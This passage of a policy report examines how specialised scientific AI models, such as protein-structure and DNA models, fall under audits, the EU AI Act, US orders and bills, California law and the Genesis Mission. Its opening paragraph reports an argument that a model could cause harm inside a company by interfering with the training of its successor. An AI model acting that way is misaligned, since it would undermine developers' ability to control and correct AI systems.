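A specialised model may not need external testing as intrusive as embedding evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for embedding partly because a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. A co-folding model can't do anything like this, because it only predicts structures when someone runs it. For such a model, an audit of the test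 data and a blind test of the finished version would answer most of the important questions.

AISB-1-Fed would be a good candidate for an audit. An auditor could check how closely the 1,056 test structures resemble each company's training data, and whether each company did better with the shared model than with one it had trained alone. The auditor could do this on the companies' own machines, so no structures would have to leave them. Three people working for two months, at $300,000 a year each, would cost $150,000. That is somewhat more than the estimated computing cost of the training run, but very little for five large drug companies. The companies would have to agree in advance to let the auditor publish an unfavourable result.

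### The EU AI Act

Governments could require such checks, but current AI laws mostly cover general models. The EU's 2024 AI Act exempts models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development, so most academic models fall outside it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a drug design model that one company sells to another, but the Act does not list drug design as a high-risk use, so few duties would apply even without the exemption.

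The Act also has rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 added a rough test, under which a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The Commission excludes narrow models, such as models of weather and physical systems, even if they exceed that number. On this test, AlphaFold 3 and IsoDDE are almost certainly not general-purpose models.

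The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must assess and reduce dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. The Commission can also designate smaller models as having systemic risk, but only if they are general-purpose. A chatbot that answers questions about viruses can therefore face strict rules while a specialised model that designs viruses faces none, even though the specialised model could be more dangerous.

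The Act exempts developers of open general-purpose models without systemic risk from some documentation requirements if they publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. Nobel and colleagues criticise the Act for not requiring transparent datasets in return. Developers can indeed keep the data private, but they must still publish a summary of their training data. The exemption also requires a licence that lets people use and modify the model freely, so a model released under terms like those for the AlphaFold 3 weights would not qualify.

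### US rules and bills

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the US government about models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Developers had to report their safety tests and how they protected the weights. These reports went to the government, not the public, and the order didn't let officials block a release. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

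The lower threshold would have covered some important models. Evo 2 has 40 billion weights and trained on about 9 trillion units of DNA, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. But computing power is a poor guide to danger. OpenDDE used about 414,000 GPU-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²³ operations if each GPU did 100 trillion useful operations a second. Its developers might have had to report it, depending on whether its training data counted as mainly sequences, even though it is a fairly harmless structure predictor. Reversing the data filtering of a protein model costs $80 and takes about 40 GPU-hours, roughly 7,000 times less computing than the threshold.

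California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the most duties. They must publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

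Congress has passed nothing comparable. A bill that Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make developers submit advanced models to a federal evaluation programme before deployment, but its threshold is also 10²⁶ operations. Companies including Anthropic have also signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

The table gives the likely position of several scientific models. The 2023 order appears only for comparison.

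| Model | EU general-purpose rules | 2023 US order, if still in force | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | Probably covered, as a version of a general model | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Evo 2 | Probably outside | Covered by the biological threshold | Outside |
| AlphaFold 3 | Outside | Probably below the threshold | Outside |
| OpenFold3 | Outside | Unclear | Outside |
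| IsoDDE and AISB-1-Fed | Outside | Unclear | Outside |

Nearly all specialised scientific models, open or closed, fall outside the main AI rules now in force. Other laws still apply to what people do with them. A company must test a drug in people before selling it, however it found the drug, and software that diagnoses patients has to meet medical device rules. These laws are probably enough for an ordinary structure predictor. The serious gap is in oversight of the few specialised models that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, because harm could occur before any product reached a regulator. A rule based on what a model can do, like the NTI's risk levels, would suit these models better than a computing threshold.

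### The Genesis Mission

Governments can also build scientific models themselves. On 24 November 2025, President Trump ordered the US Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the department's supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI models and automated laboratories into one platform. The mission's priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors (Holland & Knight, 2025).

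The programme grew quickly to 297 projects in its first year, including 18 that the Department of Energy added in October 2026 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department's own summary of its achievements, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), reports billions of dollars in partnerships with companies, but the size of these partnerships doesn't show how much science they have produced.

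The platform uses a form of managed access. The order requires uniform vetting and cybersecurity standards for outside partners but leaves most questions of ownership to the department. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the department must write policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use, along with standard agreements for sharing models.

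Older laws partly fill the gap. Universities and companies can generally own what they invent with federal money, and the government keeps a licence to use it. When a national laboratory works with a company under a cooperative research agreement, it can keep commercially valuable results secret for up to five years. A Genesis model built under such an agreement could therefore be kept private at first, like a consortium model that members use exclusively before its release, but nobody would have to release it after the five years.

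The department generally requires the researchers it funds to make their papers free to read and to share the data behind them. The Genesis order doesn't create a general duty to publish weights or training code. Taxpayers could therefore pay for a model and get only a paper about it, which is roughly what DeepMind first released for AlphaFold 3.

The department is formally subject to more oversight than a private company. Congress controls its budget, and its inspector general can investigate it. But the order's annual progress reports go to the President, and US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold companies' trade secrets. The department also promotes the mission while deciding who may use the platform. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would put the department in charge of evaluating advanced AI, including models from its Genesis partners. A separate agency would be a better choice.

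The mission may also affect how much open research the government funds. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. If money did move from ordinary university grants to projects on a vetted platform, outsiders might have fewer models to inspect. Gil also described his vision of an "Internet of Science". The department could make the mission fit that name better by publishing the weights of low-risk models by default and giving a reason and a review date for each one it keeps closed.
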